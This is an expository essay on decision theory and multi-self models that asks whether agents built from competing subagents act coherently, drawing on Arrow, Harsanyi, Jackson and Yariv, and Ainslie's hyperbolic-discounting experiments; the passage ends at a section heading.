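# Do agents built from competing subprocesses become coherent goal pursuers?

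## What it means for a divided agent to be coherent

Economists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers often describe a person, an animal or a machine as a collection of parts that want different things. Each part is a *subagent*, and the whole is a *composite agent*, which an observer judges by its choices. Researchers have long asked in the study of self-control, and more recently in artificial intelligence, whether composite agents come to act like one agent with one set of goals, and what would cause this. The answer depends on what "acting like one agent" requires. Most of the vocabulary for describing those requirements comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit together with its beliefs and desires.

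Suppose a dieter decides at noon to refuse dessert at dinner, but at eight she orders the cake, as she expected she would. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar conflict in himself in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). If he could settle the matter in advance, he would rule out dessert, but he knew he would want it and eat it when the time came.

A dieter who gives in to dessert can be seen as one agent who fails to do what she wants, or as two agents who take turns. Schelling thought that people act as if two selves alternated in command, but he declined to say whether there really are two. He was struck that people manage themselves with methods they would use on somebody else, such as putting the alarm clock across the room. In an earlier essay, Schelling (1980) described one self who wants to be lean and another who wants dessert, both contending for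 control. Economists have since modeled this conflict as a formal game. In *The Resolution Game*, the players are a planning self and an enjoying self, who control the body at different times.

A person whose wants merely change over the day is not divided in this sense. Schelling gives the example of a traveller who expects to want to watch a film on television tonight. Ordinarily, he makes sure his hotel room has a television, because he treats his later preferences as the ones that count, as an impartial judge would. A divided traveller foresees the same wish but asks for a room without a television, and Schelling himself would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The divided traveller has no impartial way to settle the conflict between his successive selves, each of which has strong preferences about what the others do while in control.

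Both descriptions of the dieter predict the same behavior at dinner, so that dinner alone cannot show which is right. Decision theorists ask whether her choices are consistent with one another, which is easier to check.

### Preferences, utility and the theorem that connects them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard account, which starts from comparisons between options. The dessert menu illustrates the terms.

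- A preference relation ranks options two at a time: at noon the dieter prefers fruit to cake.
- Completeness: for any two options, the agent ranks at least one of them as high as the other. A diner who cannot rank cheese against cake in any way, even as equals, has incomplete preferences.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers fruit to yoghurt and yoghurt to cake must prefer fruit to cake.
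- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two options does not change their ranking. If fruit beats cake, then a coin flip between fruit and coffee beats a coin flip between cake and coffee.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A diner who ranks yoghurt between fruit and cake will find some gamble on those two as good as the yoghurt.
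- A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, for instance 0 for cake and 1 for fruit.
- Expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability: a coin flip between outcomes worth 4 and 10 has an expected utility of 7.

Incomplete preferences are easy to confuse with indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates the difference with Kay, who cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. If she were indifferent, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday, but she still cannot rank the two.

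Preferences between gambles determine the spacing of utility numbers. Suppose that at noon the dieter finds yoghurt exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of fruit and a one-quarter chance of cake. If cake is 0 and fruit is 1, yoghurt must be 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 for cake, yoghurt and fruit would describe her preferences equally well. If the noon self and the evening self each have a utility function, their preferences alone do not fix a common unit, so we cannot yet tell whether the cake harms one self more than it benefits the other.

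In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result. Let L and M be lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes x. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x).

An agent is *coherent* if its choices maximise the expected value of one utility function. Lionel Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximising expected utility. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* likewise treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of a decision procedure. The agent need not calculate expected utility or even have the concept.

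The theorem therefore constrains only an agent's choices. An agent with many competing parts can be coherent if the choices they produce together satisfy the axioms. An agent without significant parts may still violate an axiom, in which case it has no such utility function. A well-fitting utility function is therefore not evidence of a single goal inside the agent, and an agent with visible internal conflict may still have one.

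Von Neumann and Morgenstern also did not show that real agents satisfy the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. In one version, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose the certain $2,400. They then face a second pair, in which one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many of them now choose the chance of $2,500. The pairs differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options of the first pair and nothing under both options of the second. By the independence axiom, a change shared by both options should not affect the choice. In utilities, the first choice requires 0.34u(2400) to exceed 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires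 the reverse.

These people's choices can count as coherent if we describe the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret, so perhaps it is a different and worse outcome than ordinary nothing. That seems reasonable here, but without some limit, finer descriptions can make any choices coherent. The dieter's reversal also disappears if we describe her options as "cake chosen at noon" and "cake chosen at eight". In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) proposes counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. People may dispute where the limit should be, but without one, calling an agent coherent tells us almost nothing about it.

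### Consistency at one moment and over time

The dieter ranks fruit above cake at noon but cake above fruit at eight. Each ranking is complete and transitive and has its own utility function. But she lacks *time consistency*, which means still preferring a plan when the time comes to carry it out, provided she has learned nothing new. If the waiter had told her the fruit was bad, switching to cake would not have been inconsistent.

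Intransitivity is a different fault, and an agent can have it at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice gives the example of Jay, who is choosing among three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is middling on both counts, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B because the difference in pay is too small to justify giving up the more stimulating work, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But Jay prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. No ranking from best to worst fits all three preferences, so Jay's problem differs from that of the dieter, who has two consistent rankings that disagree with each other.

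Shefrin (2025) describes reversals over time both in people who keep putting off a task and in people who plan to accept a risk tomorrow but back out as events unfold. In *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2010) attributes reversals involving temptations like the cake to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls roughly in inverse proportion to its delay.

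An agent who foresees a reversal in its preferences can use *precommitment*, which means removing or penalising a future option in advance. Ulysses would most like to sail past the sirens unbound, hear them and go home. A naïve Ulysses tries this, loses the will to leave and stays on the island for good. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts this and has the crew tie him to the mast. He gets home, but suffers some humiliation that a time-consistent traveller would have avoided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his initial choice is wise given what he can predict, but his course as a whole is worse than another that was physically open to him. An agent can therefore be incoherent as a whole even if each of its successive selves acts sensibly.

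### The money pump

The usual argument for coherence is that somebody could exploit an incoherent agent. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

In an example from the entry on dynamic choice, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to trade a computer for one he or she prefers. Alex starts with computer C and $100. A dealer offers B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar. Alex accepts each offer and finishes with computer C and $97, and the dealer can then repeat the same offers.

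A money pump needs a cycle of preferences, but the cycle can form over time. A dieter with a cake voucher might pay a small fee at noon to exchange it for a fruit voucher, then pay again at eight to change it back. Ainslie describes the general form, in which a trader buys something from an inconsistent person whenever she values it less and sells it back to her when she values it more.

Foresight protects Alex against the simple version. If Alex knows all three offers in advance, the last trade will plainly go through, so accepting the second amounts to buying back computer C for the full round of fees. Alex therefore stops after the first trade, having paid a dollar for a computer that Alex does prefer. Gustafsson answers with a pump that works on agents who plan ahead. Alex now starts with computer A, and the dealer announces three offers, any of which ends the dealing if Alex accepts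 it:

1. Keep A and pay a dollar.
2. If Alex refuses, swap A for B at no charge.
3. If Alex refuses again, swap A for C at no charge.

Alex reasons backwards from the last offer, where Alex would take C over A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and since Alex prefers B to C, Alex would accept the second offer and take B. Refusing the first offer then means getting B, but Alex would rather have A and be a dollar poorer than have B. So Alex pays a dollar to keep a computer that Alex could have kept for free. A cleverer agent with the same preferences would do no better, because the loss comes from the preferences being cyclic.

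Gustafsson extends such arguments to completeness and independence, although philosophers dispute whether avoiding exploitation requires complete preferences. An exploitable agent may also never lose anything. Alex loses money only if a dealer turns up who knows the cycle and can make the offers. Even then, the loss gives Alex a reason to change but doesn't show that Alex will.

### Coherence without competence, and the reverse

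Coherence requires little skill and few goals. An agent indifferent between all outcomes satisfies all four axioms, with a utility function that assigns every outcome the same number. A thermostat does slightly more, turning on the heat whenever the room is colder than its setting, and a simple utility function over temperatures can describe this behaviour. Levine shows how weakly the thermostat pursues a temperature by connecting its output to an air conditioner. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat now turns on the air conditioner, and the temperature falls further. Its responses are as regular as before, but they serve the goal only while the surrounding equipment stays the same.

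An agent can be competent, meaning able to bring about outcomes in varied circumstances, even when it is quite divided and inconsistent. In a car manufacturer, for example, the sales staff want many models, the production staff want few, and the board may approve a new model in March and then cut its budget in June. It would be hard to fit one utility function to the firm's decisions, yet the firm still produces cars in great numbers and finds another supplier when one fails. Calling an agent a coherent goal pursuer implies that it has some competence and that its choices are consistent, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

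### Three readings of the question

The question of whether divided agents become coherent can mean any of three things. The most abstract is whether a divided agent *can* be coherent. This can largely be settled by proof, by specifying the subagents' preferences and the rule that turns them into choices, then checking the result against the axioms.

On a second reading, an agent is coherent if an observer can describe its choices as if they came from one utility function. The observer can nearly always do this for a short record of choices. For example, a diner who has fruit on Monday and cake on Tuesday may like variety. The description becomes informative when the same function, defined over outcomes the observer listed beforehand, also predicts Wednesday's order. The function may predict choices from one menu but not another, so an agent can be nearly coherent over a narrow range of choices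 and far from coherent elsewhere.

On the remaining reading, which is causal, the question is whether anything pushes a divided agent towards coherence. Levine suggests that competition may, since agents with exploitable preferences lose resources to others. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions with a numerical reward. Levine cautions that the trained system often does not adopt the reward as its own effective utility function, especially once its surroundings differ from those of training. An explicit objective may therefore push the system towards coherence less than it seems to. For people, Ainslie reports the usual view that competition for survival has favoured consistent valuation of the future, but points out that much inconsistency has survived. Experienced addicts, for example, try hard to stop and still go back to their habits, often fully aware of what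 will follow.

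## Why consistent subagents can form an inconsistent whole

Several theorems from economics show that a composite agent often lacks a utility function, even when each of its subagents has one and is perfectly rational by the standards of decision theory. The inconsistency comes from the rule that combines the subagents' preferences.

### Majority votes that go in a circle

Suppose three subagents choose the dieter's dessert by majority vote. The options are fruit (A), sorbet (B) and cake (C), and the cake is cheap tonight.

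- The subagent concerned with health ranks A over B over C.
- The subagent concerned with taste ranks B over C over A.
- The subagent concerned with cost ranks C over A over B.

A beats B on health and cost, B beats C on health and taste, and C beats A on taste and cost. These two-to-one votes form a cycle, although none of the three individual rankings contains one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in elections in 1785. A dealer could exploit this dieter in the same way he exploited Alex over the computers.

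The dieter's dessert now depends on the order of the votes, because whichever dessert enters last wins. She eats cake if she compares fruit with sorbet first and then compares the winner with cake, but she eats fruit if she starts with sorbet and cake.

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that something similar happens when one person judges by several criteria. For *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off, Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Seventeen students chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. About eight would be expected to do so if all 62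 had flipped a coin for every choice.

May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function can describe people's preferences, even approximately. His figures support a weaker conclusion, since most of the students did not make circular choices. He also could not observe whether any student was deciding by a majority vote among criteria, but his result does show that a person can produce the pattern one would expect from such a vote.

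### Arrow's theorem and how a mind might escape it

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rules other than majority voting also have problems. His theorem applies to two or more subagents ranking three or more options, and it places four conditions on the rule that combines their rankings.

- The rule works for every combination of complete, transitive rankings that the subagents might have.
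- It always gives the composite agent a complete, transitive ranking.
- If every subagent prefers A to B, so does the composite agent.
- The composite agent's ranking of A against B depends only on how the subagents rank A against B. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is a different condition from the independence axiom for gambles.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies all four. In a dictatorship, the composite agent prefers A to B whenever one particular subagent does, whatever the others want.

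Majority voting fails the second condition. A points system avoids cycles but fails the fourth. Suppose each subagent gives two points to its favourite dessert, one to the next and none to the last. Fruit, sorbet and cake then tie with three points each. Now suppose the taste subagent moves cake to last place, below fruit. Fruit rises to four points and overtakes sorbet, which still has three, although no subagent has changed how it ranks fruit against sorbet.

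A mind need not meet all these conditions. Its subagents share a body and a history, so they may never hold some of the rankings that cause cycles. Suppose, for instance, that they disagree only about how large a slice of cake to have, and each likes a size less the further it is from that subagent's favourite. Then the median subagent's favourite beats every other size in a majority vote.

The fourth condition is also doubtful for a mind. It rules out any use of the strength of preferences, since the rule can use only each subagent's ranking of the options. If a very hungry subagent pushes harder for food than a slightly hungry one, the theorem does not apply. A mind may not need a complete ranking either, because it only has to choose something from each set of options it actually faces. But a mind that escapes the theorem by lacking a complete ranking may still choose in cycles.

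### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes

Once strength of preference counts, a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities is the obvious way to combine them. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a society and its members, but it applies equally to a composite agent and its subagents. Suppose that each subagent maximises expected utility, that the composite agent does too, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the composite agent respects unanimity, so that it ranks x at least as high as y whenever every subagent does. Then, apart from an arbitrary constant, its utility function must have the form

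W(x) = θ₁u₁(x) + θ₂u₂(x) + … + θₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ is the utility function of subagent i and no weight θᵢ is negative.

In outline, the proof represents each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the subagents. If two lotteries have the same list, every subagent is indifferent between them, so the composite agent must be too, and its utility therefore depends only on the list. A coin flip between two lotteries has a list halfway between theirs. Because the composite agent maximises expected utility, its utility for the coin flip must also be halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities plus a constant satisfies this condition.

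The theorem assumes that the composite agent is coherent, so it does not show that coherent subagents make a coherent whole. Suppose one subagent wants to spend the evening painting and another wants to spend it with friends. Each gets utility 1 from its preferred evening and 0 from the other. The composite agent ranks every plan by the lower of the two expected utilities, perhaps out of fairness. It respects unanimity, but it values either evening at 0 and a coin flip between them at 0.5. This violates the independence axiom, which requires an agent that is indifferent between the two evenings to be indifferent between each of them and the coin flip. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967, arguing that a society may care about giving people a fair chance.

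Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. Since utility has no fixed unit, doubling a subagent's utilities and halving its weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Danan notes that the weights are almost arbitrary unless something fixes the utility functions first. The subagents might bargain over their weights, but the theorem does not require them to. It also does not cover subagents whose beliefs differ.

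Subagents with incomplete preferences cause a further problem. Danan represents each such subagent by a set of utility functions, and the subagent ranks x at least as high as y only when every function in the set does. He then considers rules for combining the preferences of any subagents of this kind. The rule must make the composite agent indifferent between two options whenever every subagent is, and it must compare two options using only the subagents' utilities for those two. Danan proves that no such rule can give the composite agent complete preferences that satisfy the independence axiom, unless it makes the agent indifferent between all options. The composite agent can keep independence and leave some pairs unranked, preferring one option only when it scores higher under every weighting in a range. Or it can rank every pair by the least favourable weighting, but then it will sometimes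 violate independence, as the agent with the free evening did.

### Combining patient and impatient subagents

A weighted sum works well enough at a single moment, but it can cause preference reversals over time. Suppose two subagents discount exponentially, so each multiplies a reward's value by its own fixed factor for every period of delay. The patient subagent's factor is 0.9 and the impatient subagent's is 0.3. The composite agent takes the plain average of their valuations.

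Suppose the composite agent can have 10 units of utility now or 15 in the next period. Both subagents value the immediate 10 at its full amount. The patient subagent values the 15 at 13.5 and the impatient one values it at 4.5, an average of 9, so the composite agent takes the 10. If both rewards are delayed by ten more periods, the average value of the 10 falls to 1.74 and that of the 15 to 2.35, so the composite agent prefers to wait for the 15.

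The patient subagent prefers the 15 in both cases, and the impatient one prefers the 10. But when the 10 is ten periods away, the impatient subagent values it at less than a ten-thousandth of a unit, so its preference has almost no effect on the average. The composite agent discounts the next period by a factor of 0.6, the period after by 0.75 and the one after that by 0.84, and the factor keeps rising towards 0.9. If it recalculates the average with equal weights in every period, it will plan to wait for the 15 but take the 10 when the time comes.

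The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv use a similar example of a two-person household in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011). They also show that when a great many subagents have discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average valuation of a reward t periods away is its immediate value divided by 1 + t. This is the hyperbolic curve that Ainslie finds behind people's reversals, even though no subagent ever reverses. A single hyperbolic evaluator would choose in the same way, so a hyperbolic curve in somebody's choices is weak evidence about what produced it.

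Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers many ways of combining subagents besides averaging. In their setup, all subagents experience the same stream of consumption c₁, c₂, c₃, … Each values the stream by a discounted sum of u(cₜ), using its own discount factor and its own smooth, increasing function u. Subagents with the same discount factor have the same preferences. The composite agent has a smooth utility function over streams and respects unanimity.

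Jackson and Yariv then require the composite agent to be time consistent in two ways. Putting the same consumption in front of two streams must not change how it ranks them, and its ranking must not depend on consumption in periods where the two streams are identical. A composite agent that satisfies both unanimity and time consistency must copy the preferences of one subagent, or of several with identical preferences. Any composite agent that responds to two subagents with different discount factors will therefore violate one of these requirements. Unlike Arrow's dictator, the subagent being copied can change when the subagents' preferences change.

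The proof shows that a compromise discount factor, such as 0.6 for the two subagents above, can make the composite agent turn down something both subagents want. Suppose the composite agent can gain 32 units of utility now and 100 two periods from now by giving up 120 in the period between. The patient subagent values this change at 32 − 108 + 81 = 5, and the impatient subagent values it at 32 − 36 + 9 = 5. But the composite agent, with a discount factor of 0.6, values it at 32 − 72 + 36 = −4 and rejects it. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such a case for any compromise factor. A factor outside the subagents' range fails more simply, because it makes the composite agent more patient, or less patient, than all of them.

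The theorem applies only when there are more than two periods and the subagents' discount factors differ. With only two periods, a compromise factor does no harm. If all the subagents share one factor, the composite agent can average their utilities for each period and stay time-consistent.

Voting does not help much. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over streams leads to cycles when at least three subagents differ only in patience and no single discount factor has a majority behind it. The subagent with the median discount factor does not settle every vote, unlike the median subagent in votes over slices of cake, because subagents can disagree about several features of a stream, including how much comes at once, how much comes in total and how evenly it is spread. Voting does avoid the reversals, since each subagent votes the same way whether the rewards are near or far.

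Jackson and Yariv also tested whether people who choose for a group reverse in this way. In a California laboratory, 60 subjects made choices that affected other participants' pay. In one pair of choices, one group member was assigned a discount factor of 0.2 and another 0.9, while a third received the same amount whatever the subject chose. An early reward was worth 105 to each of the first two members, and a larger reward one period later was worth 32 and 144. When both rewards were delayed by a period, the early one was worth 21 and 95 to them, and the late one 6 and 130. More than a third of the subjects chose the early reward in the first case and the late one in the second. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) classed three quarters of the subjects as biased towards the present and fewer than two percent as time-consistent.

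### Letting the weights drift

The laboratory subjects, however, chose only once between fixed streams. They never had to carry out a plan or choose again after the group had received its first payments. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that the experiment therefore provides little evidence about time consistency. They make the same objection to the theorem, which they say conflates three properties.

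- Time consistency: today's ranking of two plans still holds when the time comes to carry them out, unlike the dieter's.
- Time invariance: the agent ranks future streams in the same way at every date, so that 10 now against 15 next period gets the same answer in any year.
- Stationarity: at a given date, pushing two streams back by the same delay does not change their ranking.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A composite agent that averages over different discount factors cannot be stationary, as the example of 10 against 15 showed, so it must lack either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes time invariance, so the agent is time-inconsistent under their definition.

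A composite agent can keep time consistency, in Millner and Heal's sense, by letting its weights drift. If subagent i has discount factor βᵢ and starts with weight wᵢ, its weight after τ periods must be

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢβᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼβⱼ^τ.

Suppose the subagents with factors 0.9 and 0.3 start with equal weights. After one period the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and after two they are 0.9 and 0.1. After ten periods, the impatient subagent has about 1/59,000 of the total weight. When the composite agent then chooses between 10 now and 15 next period, it waits, as it planned to.

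But the composite agent's choices now depend on its starting date. An agent with the same subagents and prospects that started ten periods later would take the 10. Over time, the impatient subagent also loses nearly all its influence, so the composite agent comes close to the dictatorship it was trying to avoid.

Whether that is unfair depends on what the impatient subagent has already had. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner with drifting weights gives each of them half and never revisits the split. A planner with constant weights returns ten years later, finds that Ada has spent most of her share, and takes some of Bertha's savings to make them equal again. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. Drifting weights are equivalent to constant weights on each twin's utility over the whole period since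 the inheritance, so what Ada has already enjoyed counts against her later claims.

Millner and Heal think drifting weights suit a fixed group of people, and cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model in which everyone in a household shares one discount factor and the weights stay constant, but found considerable support for one in which the weights drift. When one group of people replaces another, as when successive generations decide how much oil to extract, Millner and Heal expect each group to start afresh.

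It is hard to say which case a person resembles. The same appetites may last for decades, so they look like a fixed group. But a person has no obvious equivalent of the birthday inheritance from which to count, and an impatient subagent that wants the 10 today has no reason to accept a low weight because of what it enjoyed last year. A divided agent could be time-consistent if its subagents' weights drifted in the right way, but something else has to keep them drifting that way.

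### When a model has too many selves

These results all describe what a composite agent will do, given its subagents. A researcher studying a person or an animal has to infer the subagents from its choices instead, and a model that allows enough subagents can fit almost any behaviour.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) considers an agent that chooses one option from every possible menu. It explains the agent's choices with a set of rankings, one of which determines the choice from each menu. In one example, taken from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, but two rankings do, and the switch is sensible because frog's legs on the menu may be a sign of a good kitchen.

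Unfortunately, with N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to fit any behaviour. The proof starts with an option b that the agent does not choose from the full menu. For each other option, one ranking puts that option first and b second. If the agent chooses an option other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option on top explains the choice. If it chooses b, the menu must lack some option x, and the ranking with x first and b second explains the choice. So even if an agent picked from ten desserts by rolling dice, nine selves taking turns, each with its own ranking, could explain its recorded choices.

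Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest counting the smallest number of rankings that can explain the behaviour. The more rankings an explanation needs, the less informative it is. They also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible behaviours that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero, so an explanation with only a few selves is informative.

Even a small number of selves may be the wrong thing to look for, because this kind of model allows only one self to act at a time. Suppose a voter always picks the middle candidate on a line from left to right. Two opposed motives in balance would explain this simply. But when there are many candidates, fitting the voter's choices takes close to the maximum number of rankings, one for each self. This measure may therefore suggest many selves in a person who is compromising between two motives.

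A model could allow for compromise by specifying how the selves' preferences combine. According to Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, even a model that specifies this exactly can typically explain any pattern of choices unless the number of selves is limited. They measure irrationality by counting violations of the rule that an option chosen from a large menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The number of violations a model is guaranteed to explain grows in proportion to its number of selves.

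Restricting the selves' preferences can also make a model testable. Suppose the selves all discount exponentially and differ only in patience, and the composite agent averages their valuations with constant weights. The agent may then become more patient as rewards move further into the future, but never less. Someone who would wait one period for the 15 rather than take the 10 today, but would choose the 10 if both rewards were a year further off, would refute this model regardless of the number of selves.

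## Conflict between motives that peak at different times

A theory of competing selves needs a limit on the number of selves. Ainslie's picoeconomics, the study of competing motives within one person, limits the number by tying each self to a reward that outweighs its rivals at some times but not at others. The selves therefore depend on preference reversals, which Ainslie traces to hyperbolic discounting.

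### Two discount curves

The psychologist James Mazur gave the hyperbolic curve its usual formula in 1987. If a reward of amount A will arrive after a delay D, its present value is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where a larger k means greater impatience. The formula for an exponential discounter is

V = Ae^(−kD).

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 per day can have 60 now or 100 tomorrow. She values the 60 at 60 and the 100 at 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. Three days earlier, she valued the 60 at 60/4 = 15 and the 100 at 100/5 = 20, so she planned to wait. The table compares her with an exponential discounter for whom rewards lose half their value with each day of delay (a k of about 0.69).

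| Time until the 60 arrives | Hyperbolic: 60 | Hyperbolic: 100 | Exponential: 60 | Exponential: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 | 20 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 day | 30 | 33.3 | 30 | 25 |
| 12 hours | 40 | 40 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| None | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The hyperbolic discounter switches her preference from the 100 to the 60 twelve hours before the 60 arrives. The exponential discounter never switches, because he always values the 60 at 1.2 times the 100. She switches because the extra day's wait for the 100 doubles the hyperbolic denominator from 1 to 2 when the 60 is available now, but only raises it from 4 to 5 when the 60 is three days away.

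People judge a change in warmth, brightness or weight in proportion to what was there before, and Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, thinks it plausible that they judge delays in a similar way.

### Reversals in pigeons and people

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, looked for the reversal in six hungry pigeons. Pecking a green key gave the bird two seconds of food after D seconds. Pecking a white key gave it four seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute whichever key the bird pecked, so it could not earn extra meals by choosing green. The experimenters varied D from 0.01 to 12 seconds over 320 sessions in 11 months.

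All six birds preferred the smaller meal when there was almost no delay, and all six switched to the larger one as the delay increased, each at a delay below 8 seconds. When the experimenters removed the delay again, four birds went back to the smaller meal on virtually every trial, but the other two kept choosing the larger one. The order of the delays does not explain this exception, because the delay had risen in steps for one of the two birds and fallen in steps for the other. A fixed hyperbolic curve does not explain it either, since the same delays should produce the same choice.

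An animal whose preferences reverse in this way can benefit, by its earlier standards, from precommitment. The psychologists Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green tested this in 1972 with pigeons that always preferred two seconds of grain immediately to four seconds of grain after a short wait. They gave the birds an earlier choice between a key that led to both options and a key that led only to the larger meal. When the options were close in time, the birds chose the key that led to both and then took the smaller meal. When the options were further away in time, the birds chose the key that led only to the larger meal.

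Ainslie's *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974) tested whether pigeons would act in advance to prevent their own impulsive choices. Pecking a key brought a small meal at once, while leaving it alone brought a larger meal later, and most birds pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the immediate meal from being offered. Three of the ten birds pecked this earlier key consistently, but only when it had this effect. Precommitment evidently does not require language or a theory of one's own weaknesses, although most of the birds failed to learn it.

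When Ainslie reviewed this evidence in 2003, nobody had run the design with people. *Restricting Temptations* (2013) reports two such studies, with 58 and 20 participants. Participants chose the larger, later reward more often when they could bind themselves to it beforehand than when they had to rely on willpower, and binding helped the more impulsive participants more.

People's preferences between sums of money reverse too. Collins describes in *Exponential discounting anomalies* how Green and colleagues (1994) offered people choices such as $20 now or $50 in three months, then added the same delay to both sums. People switched to the larger sum when the added delay was long enough. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) found that 34 of 36 people switched from the larger reward to the smaller one as both came closer.

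Ainslie reports that people reversed their preferences when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or when money was delayed by weeks or longer, but not when experimenters paid them small amounts during a single session. This may be because they could not spend the money until the session was over.

Ainslie considers the animal experiments crucial because people may say what they think is rational, or what they think the experimenter wants to hear. But pigeons discount much more steeply than people do. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate that food lost three quarters of its value to pigeons when it was delayed by one second, which implies a k of 3 per second. A person indifferent between $20 now and $50 in three months has a k of 0.5 per month, which is more than ten million times smaller. The human and pigeon curves may therefore have different causes even if they have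 the same shape.

### From the curve to a population of interests

Ainslie uses these reversals to divide a person into *interests*, each of which is the set of behaviours that a particular reward has selected and sustains. Picoeconomics, Ainslie's website, describes a person as a population of such learned processes, which compete or combine depending on how much reward they are expected to bring.

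Suppose a woman wants to lose weight but also likes ice cream. In the morning, the prospect of being slimmer outweighs that of ice cream and rewards behaviour such as choosing a route home that avoids the ice-cream shop. If she is outside the shop at six, ice cream is worth more to her for a while, and the prospect of eating it rewards behaviour such as deciding that today is an exception. She has a diet interest and an ice-cream interest because each reward dominates at a different time and supports behaviour that interferes with getting the other.

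A person who likes both chocolate and vanilla ice cream but can have only one scoop does not have a chocolate interest or a vanilla interest. Both flavours are available at the same moment, so she compares them and takes the one she prefers. If she prefers vanilla, no earlier or later preference for chocolate gives her a reason to keep herself away from it. She would have such interests only if she regularly preferred chocolate from a distance and vanilla at the counter.

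A researcher must find a preference reversal before adding an interest, which limits the theory and makes interests far fewer than desires. Someone who discounts exponentially at a constant rate k could have any number of desires but no interests in this sense, because the passage of time alone would never change which option she preferred.

In Ainslie's model, a person chooses whichever option has the greatest discounted reward at that moment. The person's interests do not need to agree on a common ranking of plans, unlike in a composite agent that averages its subagents' valuations. At six o'clock, the diet interest can affect the woman's choice only through the value dieting still has for her then, and through anything she did earlier to keep ice cream out of reach. Ainslie compares the person to a marketplace, in which a plan made at one moment has to compete again with the alternatives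 at later ones.

In Ainslie's view, the interests partly cooperate while they compete for selection, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Breakdown of Will*. The woman outside the shop still values being slim, but she values the ice cream more. Ainslie calls the relationship between the interests limited warfare.

One person with one hyperbolic curve is enough to explain a single choice between 60 and 100, so the idea of interests adds nothing there. The idea is useful for explaining behaviour aimed at a later choice, such as the woman's detour around the shop or the pigeons' pecks on the early key. Even then, the detour is what she prefers in the morning. An interest is a name for behaviour that one reward sustains over time, and nothing in the reversal experiments requires it to be a separate agent with its own beliefs and plans.

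### How well the hyperbola fits adults

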